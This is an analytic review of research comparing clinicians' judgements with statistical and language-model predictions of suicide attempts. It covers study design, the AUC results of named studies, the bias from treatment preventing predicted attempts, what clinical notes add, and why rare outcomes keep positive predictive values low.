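Researchers follow every patient for the same 30 days and apply one definition of a suicide attempt to all of them. Whoever judges whether an event was an attempt should not know what the clinician or the algorithm predicted. The comparison should exclude any patients whose data developers used to build the algorithm.

The way a study identifies suicide attempts can favour one prediction method over another. A hospital's codes miss attempts that the patient survived at home or that another hospital treated. They also favour algorithms that use the same hospital's codes, because frequent patients have both a long record and a better chance that staff will record their next attempt. Follow-up surveys find attempts that no hospital treated, but they favour questionnaires, because a patient who hides suicidal thoughts on the first form may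 also hide an attempt on the next one.

### Forecasts for emergency patients in Boston

Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*, came fairly close to this design. They enrolled adults seen by the psychiatry service in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital between 2015 and 2017. They excluded patients who were acutely intoxicated, floridly psychotic or otherwise unable to consent. They approached 2,532 patients, of whom 1,818 completed the first survey.

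The researchers collected three kinds of information at the visit. The treating clinician rated the likelihood of a suicide attempt within one month and within six months, in steps of ten percentage points, and reported any suicidal thoughts or attempts in the past week. Patients spent about 25 minutes on a tablet answering 67 to 97 questions and doing two reaction-time tests. An algorithm calculated a risk score from the diagnostic codes, laboratory results, procedures and medications in the patient's earlier records, using the method described in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*. The score left out the current visit, so the algorithm, unlike the clinician, had no information about why the patient had come.

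The researchers counted attempts recorded in either follow-up surveys or hospital codes, and weighted the results to account for patients lost to follow-up. They estimated that 12.9% of patients attempted suicide within a month and 22.0% within six months. They trained their prediction models on 70% of the sample and tested them on the rest.

| Information used | AUC at one month (standard error) | AUC at six months (standard error) |
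|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 (0.04) | 0.60 (0.04) |
| Earlier records | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.65 (0.04) |
| Clinician and records | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.67 (0.04) |
| Patient's questionnaire | 0.76 (0.04) | 0.77 (0.03) |
| Questionnaire and records | 0.77 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.03) |
| All three | 0.78 (0.04) | 0.78 (0.03) |

The evidence that the records did better than the clinicians is weak. At one month the difference is 0.04. If the two errors were independent, its standard error would be

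√(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.064

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.17. Both methods ranked the same patients, so the true interval may be somewhat narrower, but probably not by enough to settle the matter. The test group was small. If the split was proportional, it had about 330 patients with one-month follow-up, around 40 of whom had attempted suicide.

By the same calculation, the questionnaire's advantage over the clinicians at one month could also be chance (0.09, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.20). The evidence for an advantage at six months is much stronger (0.17, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.27). Adding the clinician's assessment and the records to the questionnaire made little difference. The questionnaire could also be much shorter, since 20 of its items plus the record score gave an AUC of 0.77 at one month.

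Nock and colleagues conclude that clinicians' assessments are "not much better than chance". That is a fair description of the six-month result but somewhat understates the one-month result, where the AUC of 0.67 is about four standard errors above 0.5. That AUC comes from a statistical model that used every item in the clinicians' survey, including their ratings, their confidence in those ratings and the reports of recent suicidal thoughts. The model could correct for clinicians who gave recent thoughts too much or too little weight, so the ratings alone may have been less accurate.

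Only 1,102 patients (61%) completed the one-month survey and 1,220 (67%) completed the six-month survey. Weighting can correct for the loss of, for example, younger patients or those with more past attempts, but not for the loss of patients who stopped answering because they had become suicidal.

The clinicians were also asked to predict a different risk from the one the study measured. The researchers asked how likely an attempt was "if untreated", because clinicians did not yet know what treatment the patient would get. The patients then received treatment, and the statistical models learned from what happened afterwards. A clinician who correctly estimated a patient's untreated risk at 60% would look wrong if treatment brought it down to 10%.

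### Clinicians' findings and their overall ratings

A much larger study by Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used ratings that clinicians made in routine care. The ratings came from 2,577 clinicians, who assessed 89,957 patients aged five or older at 12 Mass General Brigham hospitals between July 2019 and February 2023 (Nonacs, 2025, *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*).

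The clinicians used a form based on SAFE-T, an American protocol for assessing suicide risk. They recorded risk factors, protective factors and the patient's answers about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, then rated the overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. *Digitalized suicide risk assessment in emergency psychiatry services* points out that SAFE-T organises information but does not turn it into a score, so the final rating depends on the clinician's judgement.

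Bentley and colleagues compared that rating with statistical models that combined all 87 items on the form. They counted a suicide attempt if an emergency department visit in the following 90 days had a code for one.

| Setting | Patients with a coded attempt within 90 days | AUC of clinician's rating (95% interval) | AUC of best model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.81) | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.90) |
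| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 (0.59 to 0.69) | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) |
| Emergency | 2.40% | 0.60 (0.55 to 0.64) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80) |

The intervals for clinicians and models do not overlap in any setting, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Results over 180 days were similar.

Clinicians had filled in all 87 items themselves, so the models had no information that the clinicians lacked. The study suggests that clinicians gather useful information and then lose some of it when they reduce it to one rating. It does not show that an algorithm can replace the interview.

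Part of that loss may come from having only four levels, which leaves many patients tied. Suppose a clinician's private risk estimates have an AUC of 0.76 and follow bell curves of equal width in patients who do and don't later attempt suicide. If the clinician rated about the top 10% "high" and everyone else "low", the AUC would drop to about 0.64. Spreading patients over four levels (50%, 35%, 12% and 3%) would lower it only to about 0.74. The form therefore explains much of the gap only if clinicians put nearly everyone in one or two levels.

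Clinicians predicted later suicide attempts better for outpatients than for emergency patients, possibly because outpatients are more varied. A clinic sees many people with mild problems and a few who are in serious danger, and the two groups are fairly easy to tell apart. Most people a psychiatrist assesses in an emergency department are in some kind of crisis.

Bentley and colleagues found a coded attempt rate of 2.40% among emergency patients, far below the 12.9% that Nock and colleagues found in a third of the time at a hospital in the same group. The two studies had different patients and also defined attempts differently. Nock and colleagues included attempts that patients reported in surveys, while Bentley and colleagues, in the larger study, counted only codes from emergency visits. If many of the attempts reported in surveys led to no coded visit, Bentley and colleagues counted some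 correct warnings as false alarms.

Tran and colleagues published an early version of this comparison in 2014, using the Australian risk checklist described earlier. They took one assessment for each of 7,399 patients, built a model on 4,911 and tested it on the other 2,488. The model used diagnoses, hospital visits, medications and demographic details such as recent changes of postcode. In predicting events within 90 days that they classed as high risk, the model had an AUC of 0.79 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.84), compared with 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) for the clinicians' overall rating. At a specificity of 97%, the model identified 28% of the patients who went on to have such an event, and clinicians identified 8%.

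The comparison favoured the model in two ways. First, the clinicians had rated suicide risk, while the model learned to predict a mixture of suicide attempts, injuries and intoxication. The high-risk events included severe head injuries, near-drowning and very high blood alcohol. The moderate-risk events included alcohol intoxication, delirium and a code for past self-harm. On a scale from 1 to 3, clinicians had given patients with moderate-risk events the same average score for suicidal ideation as patients with neither kind of event (1.08), but a higher score for substance abuse (1.58 against 1.22).

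Tran and colleagues also adjusted the model until it did about equally well on the patients they built it on and the patients they tested it on. Because the test patients influenced the model, its AUC may be a little too high.

In line with the later study, they found that a statistical combination of the 18 checklist items and demographic details predicted events significantly better than the clinicians' overall rating did. The checklist answers had some predictive value, but clinicians did not make the best use of them.

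### Adding a model to a screening questionnaire

*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an algorithm would add anything to a hospital's existing screening for suicidal thoughts. The study used 120,398 visits by 83,394 adults to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Nurses asked the questions in a short version of the Columbia scale, which covers the wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, method, intent, plan and past behaviour. At the start of each visit, a model also calculated a risk score that staff did not see, using diagnoses, medications, earlier visits, demographic details and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood.

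This tests a set of fixed questions more than clinical judgement. The researchers used a statistical formula to turn the answers into a risk estimate, and the nurses made no predictions themselves. The outcome was a diagnostic code for a suicide attempt, recorded at the same medical centre.

| Method | AUC, 7 days | AUC, 30 days | AUC, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using records | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
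| Columbia answers | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Best combination | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The answers predicted attempts better than the records did over the first week, and about as well over six months. This is probably because the questions are mostly about how the patient feels now, while the records describe a history that changes slowly.

The best combination used the Columbia answers if a patient reported any suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and the model otherwise. This works because the questionnaire cannot rank patients who deny everything. Patients denied everything at 31% of visits followed by an attempt within 30 days and at 96% of other visits. In about 30% of the pairs that make up the AUC (0.31 × 0.96), both patients therefore denied everything and are more or less tied on the questionnaire. If the model orders 73% of those pairs correctly, instead of the 50% expected by chance,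 the AUC should rise by about 0.07, from 0.82 to 0.89, which matches the increase the researchers found.

The model needed a long record to identify attempts that the Columbia answers missed. Over 180 days, 73 attempts followed visits that were in the top tenth for risk by the model's score but not by the Columbia answers. These patients had a median of 126 visits on record, compared with 77 for attempts that were in the top tenth only by the Columbia answers. Both methods could easily miss someone new to the hospital who denies suicidal thoughts.

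Screening did much worse in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, May 2026). The study covered 26,896 emergency visits by 7,897 adults, nearly all of them American Indian, at an Indian Health Service hospital in the south-western United States. Staff asked the four Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which cover wishing to die, feeling better off dead, thoughts of killing oneself and any past attempt. A locally developed model calculated the risk of an attempt or death by suicide within 90 days.

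Goklish and colleagues tested two ways of combining the questionnaire and the model. In parallel use, a patient counts as at risk if either one flags them, while serial use requires both. The table shows their results converted to numbers per 10,000 visits, about 38 of which were followed by a suicide attempt or death by suicide.

| Rule | Visits flagged | Visits before an attempt or suicide that it flagged |
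|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire alone | 306 | 7 |
| Model alone, top 5% | 465 | 16 |
| Model alone, top 25% | 2,510 | 30 |
| Either, with model's top 5% | 676 | 18 |
| Either, with model's top 25% | 2,600 | 30 |
| Both, with model's top 5% | 95 | 5 |
| Both, with model's top 25% | 205 | 6 |

Requiring both the model and the questionnaire to flag a visit gives the fewest false alarms but misses most later suicide attempts. Accepting either flag finds more, but once the model flags a quarter of visits, the questionnaire adds almost nothing. Even under the strictest rule, about 95% of flagged visits are false alarms, mainly because suicide attempts are so rare.

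Serial use would also mean not screening patients whom the model rates as low risk. Goklish and colleagues consider this ethically doubtful and impractical where hospitals already screen everyone. They would rather use the model to flag at-risk patients who screen negative or whom staff never screen. In their study, 37% of emergency visits had no documented screening.

The model outperformed the questionnaire in this sample, but the comparison was uneven. At its stricter cut-off, the model flagged about 50% more visits than the questionnaire did, and its inputs included earlier screening results. The 102 visits before an attempt or suicide also came from only 55 patients, and the 95% interval for the questionnaire's 18% sensitivity runs from 7% to 28%. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025) made a fairer comparison in children by letting both methods flag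 the same share of patients. Goklish and colleagues reported that the algorithm found 51% of later attempts and screening found 37%.

It is not clear why screening worked so much better at Vanderbilt. The questionnaires, patients and follow-up periods differed, and nobody has validated the ASQ in American Indian populations. Only 3.1% of visits led to a positive result, although one question covers any past attempt. This suggests that some patients did not want to answer or that staff asked in a hurry. Goklish and colleagues did not record how staff asked the questions, so they could not test either explanation.

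### GPT-4 and clinicians reading the same text

None of these models used free text. In *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction*, Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model and clinicians the same text, written by patients rather than clinicians. The patients were new to Brightside Health, an American company that provides mental health care online, and were answering the question "In your own words, what are you feeling or experiencing?" Their answers averaged 50 to 58 words.

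Three psychiatrists and three psychologists read answers from 460 patients and judged whether each patient would report suicidal ideation with a specific plan during treatment. GPT-4 answered the same question after seeing three worked examples that the clinicians did not get. Patients reported the outcome in questionnaires, and the study did not measure suicide attempts. 140 patients reported a plan on the same day they wrote their answers, so identifying them did not require predicting the future. Another 120 first reported a plan later, on average about two months after starting treatment, and the other 200 never reported any suicidal thoughts.

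Both sides then learned whether the patient had ever attempted suicide, and answered again.

| Basis for the answer | Sensitivity, plan at intake | Sensitivity, plan later | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past attempt alone | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, text only | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Clinicians' average, text only | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, text and past attempt | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
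| Clinicians' average, text and past attempt | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.59 instead of 0.84 for GPT-4, but the counts of patients support 0.84.)

GPT-4 identified more of the patients who later reported a plan than the clinicians did, but mainly because it predicted a plan more often. Balanced accuracy for this group was 0.63 for GPT-4 with all the information and 0.66 for the clinicians. Predicting a plan for everyone with a past attempt also gave 0.63. The clinicians became more accurate when they learned about past attempts, but GPT-4 seems to have given past attempts too much weight.

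Asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts would have predicted later plans far better than either GPT-4 or the clinicians did. Of the 120 patients who later reported a plan, 86 (72%) had reported some suicidal thoughts on their intake questionnaire. None of the 200 comparison patients had, because the researchers chose only patients who reported no such thoughts. The researchers withheld these answers from GPT-4 and the clinicians, so the study tested how much they could infer from a short text, not how well a clinic could predict suicidal plans.

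All four authors were employees and shareholders of Brightside Health, which funded the study and employed the six clinicians. They describe GPT-4's results as approaching those of clinicians on several measures, and the figures for the text alone roughly support this. The version they tested dates from November 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

| Study | Human side | What the algorithm used | Did it read free text? |
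|---|---|---|---|
| Nock and colleagues | Emergency clinicians' forecasts | Structured records and patients' questionnaires | No |
| Bentley and colleagues | Clinicians' four-level ratings | 87 items from the same assessment | No |
| Tran and colleagues | Clinicians' overall ratings | Codes, visits, medications, demographic details | No |
| Wilimitis and colleagues | Answers to nurses' questions | Structured records | No, only whether a nurse had left a comment |
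| Goklish and colleagues | Answers to a screening questionnaire | Structured records, including past screening | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Six clinicians reading patients' text | The same text | Yes, but not clinical notes |

These studies are evidence about predictions from structured data and questionnaires, so they cannot show whether software that reads clinical notes predicts suicide attempts better than the clinicians who wrote the notes.

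### When treatment prevents the predicted attempt

If a clinician recognises that a patient is in danger, admits the patient and prevents an attempt, all these comparisons count the clinician's prediction as a false positive. An invented example shows how much this could matter. A clinician assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would attempt suicide without treatment. The clinician flags 100 patients as high risk, including 40 of those 100, and only the flagged patients receive treatment. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

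| Effect of treatment | Attempts among flagged patients | Attempts among others | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents none | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Prevents half | 20 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Prevents three-quarters | 10 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The clinician's judgement is the same in every row. If treatment prevented 35 of the 40 attempts, the flagged patients would attempt suicide less often than the others, and the clinician would seem to predict less accurately than chance.

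If nobody acts on an algorithm's scores, treatment should lower its measured accuracy less than the clinician's. If its scores were unrelated to the clinician's flags, treatment would prevent attempts about equally among its high and low scorers, and its AUC would hardly change. Algorithms that learn from past outcomes can also learn the effect of treatment. If a hospital admits everyone with a suicide plan and admission prevents attempts, a model trained on the hospital's records will give a plan less weight. The model may predict attempts under usual care very well, but using its low scores as a reason to stop admitting such patients would be dangerous.

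The problem affects most of these studies. In Tran and colleagues' study at Barwon Health, the patient's care depended on the risk rating. At the Indian Health Service hospital, behavioural health staff further assessed patients who screened positive. The imbalance is clearest in the Vanderbilt study, where a positive Columbia screen prompted staff to intervene while the model's score stayed hidden. Wilimitis and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected the screen's results. The screen still predicted attempts better than the model over the first month, so the true difference may have been larger.

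Nock and colleagues think the bias in their study may be slight, because hospital admission does not seem to prevent many suicides. But a clinician who is worried about a patient can also arrange safety planning and follow-up contact, which the same paper recommends as effective.

*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' risk ratings of American veterans with suicides over the following year. After adjustment for other factors, the risk of suicide was 74% higher in patients rated at high long-term risk than in those rated low. It was 39% higher in patients rated at intermediate short-term risk. The researchers do not list a high short-term rating among those linked to a raised risk. Intensive treatment of patients with that rating could explain the omission, but so could a small number of them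 or the adjustment for suicidal ideation and other items on the same form.

Treatment probably does not explain the whole gap between clinicians and algorithms. In the invented example, a treatment that halves the number of attempts lowers the clinician's AUC by 0.09, while the gaps in Bentley and colleagues' study were 0.10 to 0.16. The results may also be biased in the clinicians' favour, because staff watch patients they have rated as high risk more closely and so are more likely to hear of an attempt and record it.

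Better follow-up cannot remove these biases, because nobody can observe what a treated patient would have done without treatment. A randomised trial avoids the problem by testing whether patients do better when clinicians have the score. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* reports a trial of alerts from the Vanderbilt model. Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, describes another trial, which began in February 2025 and is planned to include 4,000 emergency patients. The researchers randomly assign whether each patient's clinician receives a risk score and will compare suicide attempts over the following six months, so an attempt that a clinician prevents will count as a success.

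## What notes add to suicide prediction, and how rare outcomes limit it

Most models that researchers have compared with clinicians' forecasts used codes, visits and questionnaires, but not clinical notes. Notes contain details that rarely have a code, such as a recent divorce or a gun at home, so a model that also uses them might predict suicide better. But very few patients die by suicide in any one year, which limits how useful even a good model can be.

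### Comparing models with and without notes

To measure what notes add, researchers train one model on structured data and another on the same data plus features from the notes. They then test both on the same patients, none of whom were in the training data. The accuracy of a notes-only model doesn't show what notes add, because much of the information it uses may already be in the structured data. The comparison also requires a good structured-data model. If that model leaves out prescriptions, for example, a mention of lithium in the notes will look like new information even though it could have come from the prescription records.

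Bayramli, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models*, made this comparison using records from Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group. They predicted patients' first recorded suicide attempt from 43,435 structured features and 2,373 concepts that software had found in notes. The notes often mentioned disorders that had no diagnostic code. Of 4,324 patients with any record of unspecified bipolar disorder, 4,053 had a mention in their notes and 1,322 had a code.

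| Type of model | AUC, structured data | AUC, notes | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| Random forest | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.902 |

Notes added nothing to the naive Bayes model, which treats every feature as separate evidence and so counts a diagnosis twice if it appears in both a code and a note. They added 0.015 to the random forest, a collection of decision trees that can weight a feature differently depending on the others. Bayramli and colleagues think this ability explains the gain. A code for drug abuse, for instance, may mean something different if the notes also mention homelessness.

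Adding notes raised the random forest's sensitivity from 50.7% to 54.5% at a specificity of 95%. The test group had 140,000 patients, 1,384 of whom attempted suicide, so the model identified about 53 more of them with notes than without. False alarms stayed at about 6,900.

Neither version could help patients with short records. Bayramli and colleagues excluded 2.3 million people who had too few visits, including 11,316 who had attempted suicide, almost a third of all patients with an attempt.

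A much simpler measure of the text gave an even smaller gain. McCoy, Castro and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Prediction of Suicide and Accidental Death After Discharge From General Hospitals*, scored discharge notes by their emotional tone, using a list of almost 3,000 words such as "glad", "pleasant", "gloomy" and "sad". They followed 458,053 patients for a median of 5.2 years, during which 235 died by suicide. A one-standard-deviation increase in positive wording was associated with a 30% lower risk of suicide, after adjustment for coded data. Yet adding tone to the coded data barely changed how well the model ranked patients by risk. The C statistic, a version of the AUC for follow-up studies, rose only from 0.737 to 0.741.

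### Veterans matched on an existing risk score

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model called REACH-VET, which calculates suicide risk from structured data. Staff contact the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores. *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Improve Electronic Health Record Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levis, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether notes contain information that this score misses. It matched each of 4,584 patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 with about five living patients who attended the same facility and had the same REACH-VET percentile.

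They excluded notes from the last five days before each death because some might have revealed the outcome. Staff often document phone calls with the family after a suicide, and the recorded date of death can be off by several days. The best model weighted words by how distinctive they were and used the remaining notes from the last 30 days. Its AUC was 0.69 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.72). With notes from the whole year, the AUC was 0.62.

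The matching makes 0.69 hard to compare with other AUCs. REACH-VET cannot distinguish between patients with the same score, so its own AUC in this sample should be 0.50. Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, checked this with veterans from the same group and got 0.50. Matching also removes much of the information that notes share with the score, such as past diagnoses, so predictions from the same notes would probably have a higher AUC in an ordinary sample of patients.

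Levis and colleagues describe the difference between 0.50 and 0.69 as 19% additional predictive accuracy. That does not mean that notes would add 0.19 to REACH-VET's AUC among all veterans. Suppose an existing score has an AUC of 0.80, and notes have an AUC of 0.69 among patients with equal scores. If both follow bell curves of equal width in cases and non-cases, each AUC corresponds to a distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The distance is 1.19 for an AUC of 0.80 and 0.70 for an AUC of 0.69. The combined distance is

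√(1.19² + 0.70²) = 1.38

which corresponds to an AUC of 0.84. Notes would thus add about 0.04. This would still be a larger gain than in the Boston studies.

Levis and colleagues also report that suicides were six times as common as expected among the 0.1% of patients whom one of their models scored highest. That result is based on only about five patients, because the test group for these notes had about 5,300. Six is also the highest ratio the study design allows, because one patient in six had died by suicide.

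It is also unclear how much of the 0.69 comes from information that only notes contain. In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) studied the same veterans using three language models that convert each note into a list of numbers. They divided the patients into three levels of REACH-VET risk. The AUC was at most 0.644 with notes alone and up to 0.75 when they added 61 structured variables.

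The matching had removed differences in REACH-VET scores, so the structured variables must contain useful information that the score does not capture. Some of what the notes seemed to add may also have been available in the structured data. Levy and colleagues did not train a model on the structured variables alone, so their study cannot separate the contribution of the notes from that of the structured variables.

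The language models did only slightly better than simple word counts, but when the structured variables were added, word counts had the highest AUC. The language models were older and fairly small, and the researchers didn't train them further, so newer ones might do better.

Dimambro and colleagues suggest that notes help most with patients classed as low-risk by the existing score. Their best models had AUCs of 0.69 for low-risk, 0.66 for moderate-risk and 0.62 for high-risk patients, although the confidence intervals overlap. Low-risk patients made up more than a third of the suicides in the sample, so ranking them better could matter. But at the cut-off used for the published recall figures, the models that combined word counts with emotional and social themes identified almost none of the patients who died. A lower cut-off would identify more of them but also raise more false alarms.

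### Large language models on discharge notes

A large language model can estimate risk from a note without training on past suicides. McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, tested a small model that writes out its reasoning and can run on consumer hardware. They gave it discharge notes from 1,995 people who later died by suicide or accident and from five matched controls for each. The small model's C statistic was 0.64 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.65), compared with 0.67 (0.66 to 0.68) for GPT-4o.

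The result is useful for hospitals that cannot send notes to an outside company, because the small model lost little accuracy. It is weaker evidence about suicide, because nearly nine in ten of the deaths were probably recorded as accidents on death certificates. The patients came from the same group of 458,053 as in the 2016 study, where only 235 of the 2,026 deaths by suicide or accident were recorded as suicides. Some of the recorded accidents may have been suicides that nobody could confirm, which is why the 2016 study also analysed the two together.

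The model's reasoning fits this mixture. Its predictions were more often correct when the reasoning mentioned substance abuse, surgery or illnesses of old age, and more often wrong when it mentioned injuries from falls. McCoy and Perlis compared one language model with another, so their figures also don't show what either would add to coded data.

### Whether the text repeats the clinician's judgement

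A note contains the clinician's opinion as well as the patient's history. If a psychiatrist writes "high risk, discussed with crisis team", a model that reads the note can predict suicide risk by relying on the psychiatrist's view. It would then repeat some of the errors in clinicians' predictions, and a hospital couldn't treat its score as an independent second opinion.

Jayasinghe, Bittar and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt*, looked for a subtle sign of such worry. Trainee psychiatrists often learn to quote patients word for word, partly to justify their decisions if questioned later. The researchers therefore expected clinicians to quote patients more when they thought the patients were at higher risk.

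The study covered 1,503 South London patients who went to hospital after a suicide attempt. It compared each patient's notes from the 30 days before admission with their notes from 61 to 90 days before it, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as sex or ethnicity. Notes contained at least one quotation for 61% of patients in the later period and 58% in the earlier one. After adjustment for appointments and days in hospital, the odds ratio was 1.09 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.30), so there was no clear increase.

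Patients both attended and missed more appointments shortly before a suicide attempt. A model could learn both patterns from structured data without reading the notes.

The null result is only weak evidence that clinicians' worry is missing from their notes. The software counted everything in quotation marks, whoever had said it. In a random sample of 25 documents from each period, 96% of quotations shortly before the attempt were from the patient, compared with 71% of the earlier ones. If those samples were typical, clinicians quoted patients about a third more often shortly before an attempt, although the total number of quotations hardly changed, but the samples are too small to be sure. The study also excluded 90% of patients admitted to hospital for a suicide attempt, because they did not have notes from both periods.

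The words that models rely on are better evidence that clinical judgement influences the predictions. In Levis and colleagues' best model, the most important terms included "suicide prevention" and "electroconvulsive". Veterans Affairs doctors tend to reserve electroconvulsive therapy for the patients at highest risk, and Levis and colleagues suggest that even a note that it was considered is a warning sign. The influential words in Levy and colleagues' study included "risk", "alert", "assessment" and "restraint". These words describe what staff thought or did, while others, such as "pain", "wife" and "gun", are more likely to describe the patient's life.

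Notes can also supply facts that coders missed. In the Bayramli study, software found the concept "suicide attempts" in the notes of 3,741 of 23,566 patients before what the researchers counted as their first attempt, compared with 563 of an equal number of patients with no recorded attempt. Some of these mentions may refer to earlier attempts that were never coded.

A direct test would require clinicians to record a probability of suicide when they write the note. Researchers could then check whether adding the notes improves predictions that already include that probability. They could also delete the risk statement and the plan from each note and measure how much less accurate the model becomes.

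### What a flag means when suicide is rare

Suppose a hospital group discharges 10,000 psychiatric patients, and 50 of them die by suicide within a year. Suppose also that a model predicts these deaths with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 498 | 523 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,452 | 9,477 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

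The model flags about 523 patients, of whom 25 die by suicide, so its positive predictive value is 4.8%. The other 25 deaths occur among patients it does not flag.

The flag still carries a lot of information. Flagged patients have a 4.8% risk, about 18 times the 0.26% risk for the rest. But 95% of the flags are false alarms, and half of the deaths are among unflagged patients, whom staff might now think of as safe.

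A likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (here 0.50 / 0.05 = 10), helps apply such results to other groups of patients. Multiplying the odds of suicide before the prediction by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, did this calculation for several groups, using one-year risks from earlier research.

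| Outcome and group | Risk in one year | Positive predictive value at a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm, after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

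The high values at the bottom depend on counting events over a year. A clinician deciding what to do this week needs a shorter forecast, which covers fewer events. The risk of self-harm after psychiatric discharge is 6.5% over a year but 2.1% over four weeks. Over four weeks, even a model with a likelihood ratio of 20 would be right about only 30% of the patients it flags.

### How case-control samples hide the false alarms

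Case-control studies include only a few controls for each case, which inflates the positive predictive value, as in the Florida study described earlier. The inflation is extreme for an outcome as rare as suicide. If researchers test the same model on the same 50 deaths, its positive predictive value depends almost entirely on how many controls they choose.

| Sample | Deaths | Controls | Correct flags | Expected false alarms | Positive predictive value |
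|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All discharged patients | 50 | 9,950 | 25 | 497.5 | 4.8% |
| Five controls per death | 50 | 250 | 25 | 12.5 | 67% |
| One control per death | 50 | 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 91% |

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same in every row because the example assumes that the controls are a random sample. In practice, controls may also be unusually easy to recognise. Cansel and colleagues (2023), whose study Spittal and colleagues reviewed, compared people in an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy controls. The positive predictive value was 84%, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it would be about 12% if 2.1% of patients harmed themselves. Even that is probably too high, since patients are harder to tell apart from each other than from healthy volunteers.

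Rebalancing does less harm if researchers confine it to the training data. Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues (2026), in *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients*, removed most of the non-cases before training models on structured data from Catalonia, but tested the models on the natural mix of patients. The best model had an AUC of 0.96, a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.58. Precision was high partly because 8.5% of the patients had attempted or died by suicide during a study period of more than six years. If only 0.5% had, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 0.07.

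### When the outcome includes the past

*Multidimensional Suicide Risk Assessment with Machine Learning using Electronic Health Records* (Scollar, Davaslioglu and colleagues, 2026) combines rebalancing with a very broad outcome. Patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston hospital database described earlier, counted as high-risk if their record contained a code for suicidal ideation, a suicide attempt, intentional self-harm or a personal history of suicidal behaviour.

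The label therefore does not separate old attempts from recent ones, and a model trained on it learns to detect recorded suicidality rather than predict the next attempt. The predictors also count diagnoses across the patient's record, so a depression diagnosis entered after an attempt could apparently help the model "predict" that attempt.

In the original data, 5.0% of patients had the outcome, and the best model had an F1 of 0.68. The researchers then kept every patient with the outcome but only three without it for each, matched by age group, which raised the share to 25%. F1 rose to 0.81 because there were fewer patients for the model to flag by mistake. Its ability to rank patients, measured by AUC, fell slightly from 0.960 to 0.953.

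The recall and precision in the rebalanced sample imply that the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the patients without the outcome. If it flagged the same share of all patients without the outcome, its precision would be about 46% instead of 84%, and its F1 would be about 0.58. This estimate is rough because matching on age also changed which patients were in the comparison group. Scollar and colleagues say that their results do not represent performance in clinical use and that the high-risk label is not a forecast.

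### The 2025 meta-analysis

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine learning models that predict suicide and hospital-treated self-harm, covering 35 million records. They calculated positive predictive values using the share of patients who had the outcome in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, so the choice of controls could not directly inflate those values.

| Outcome and design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
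|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

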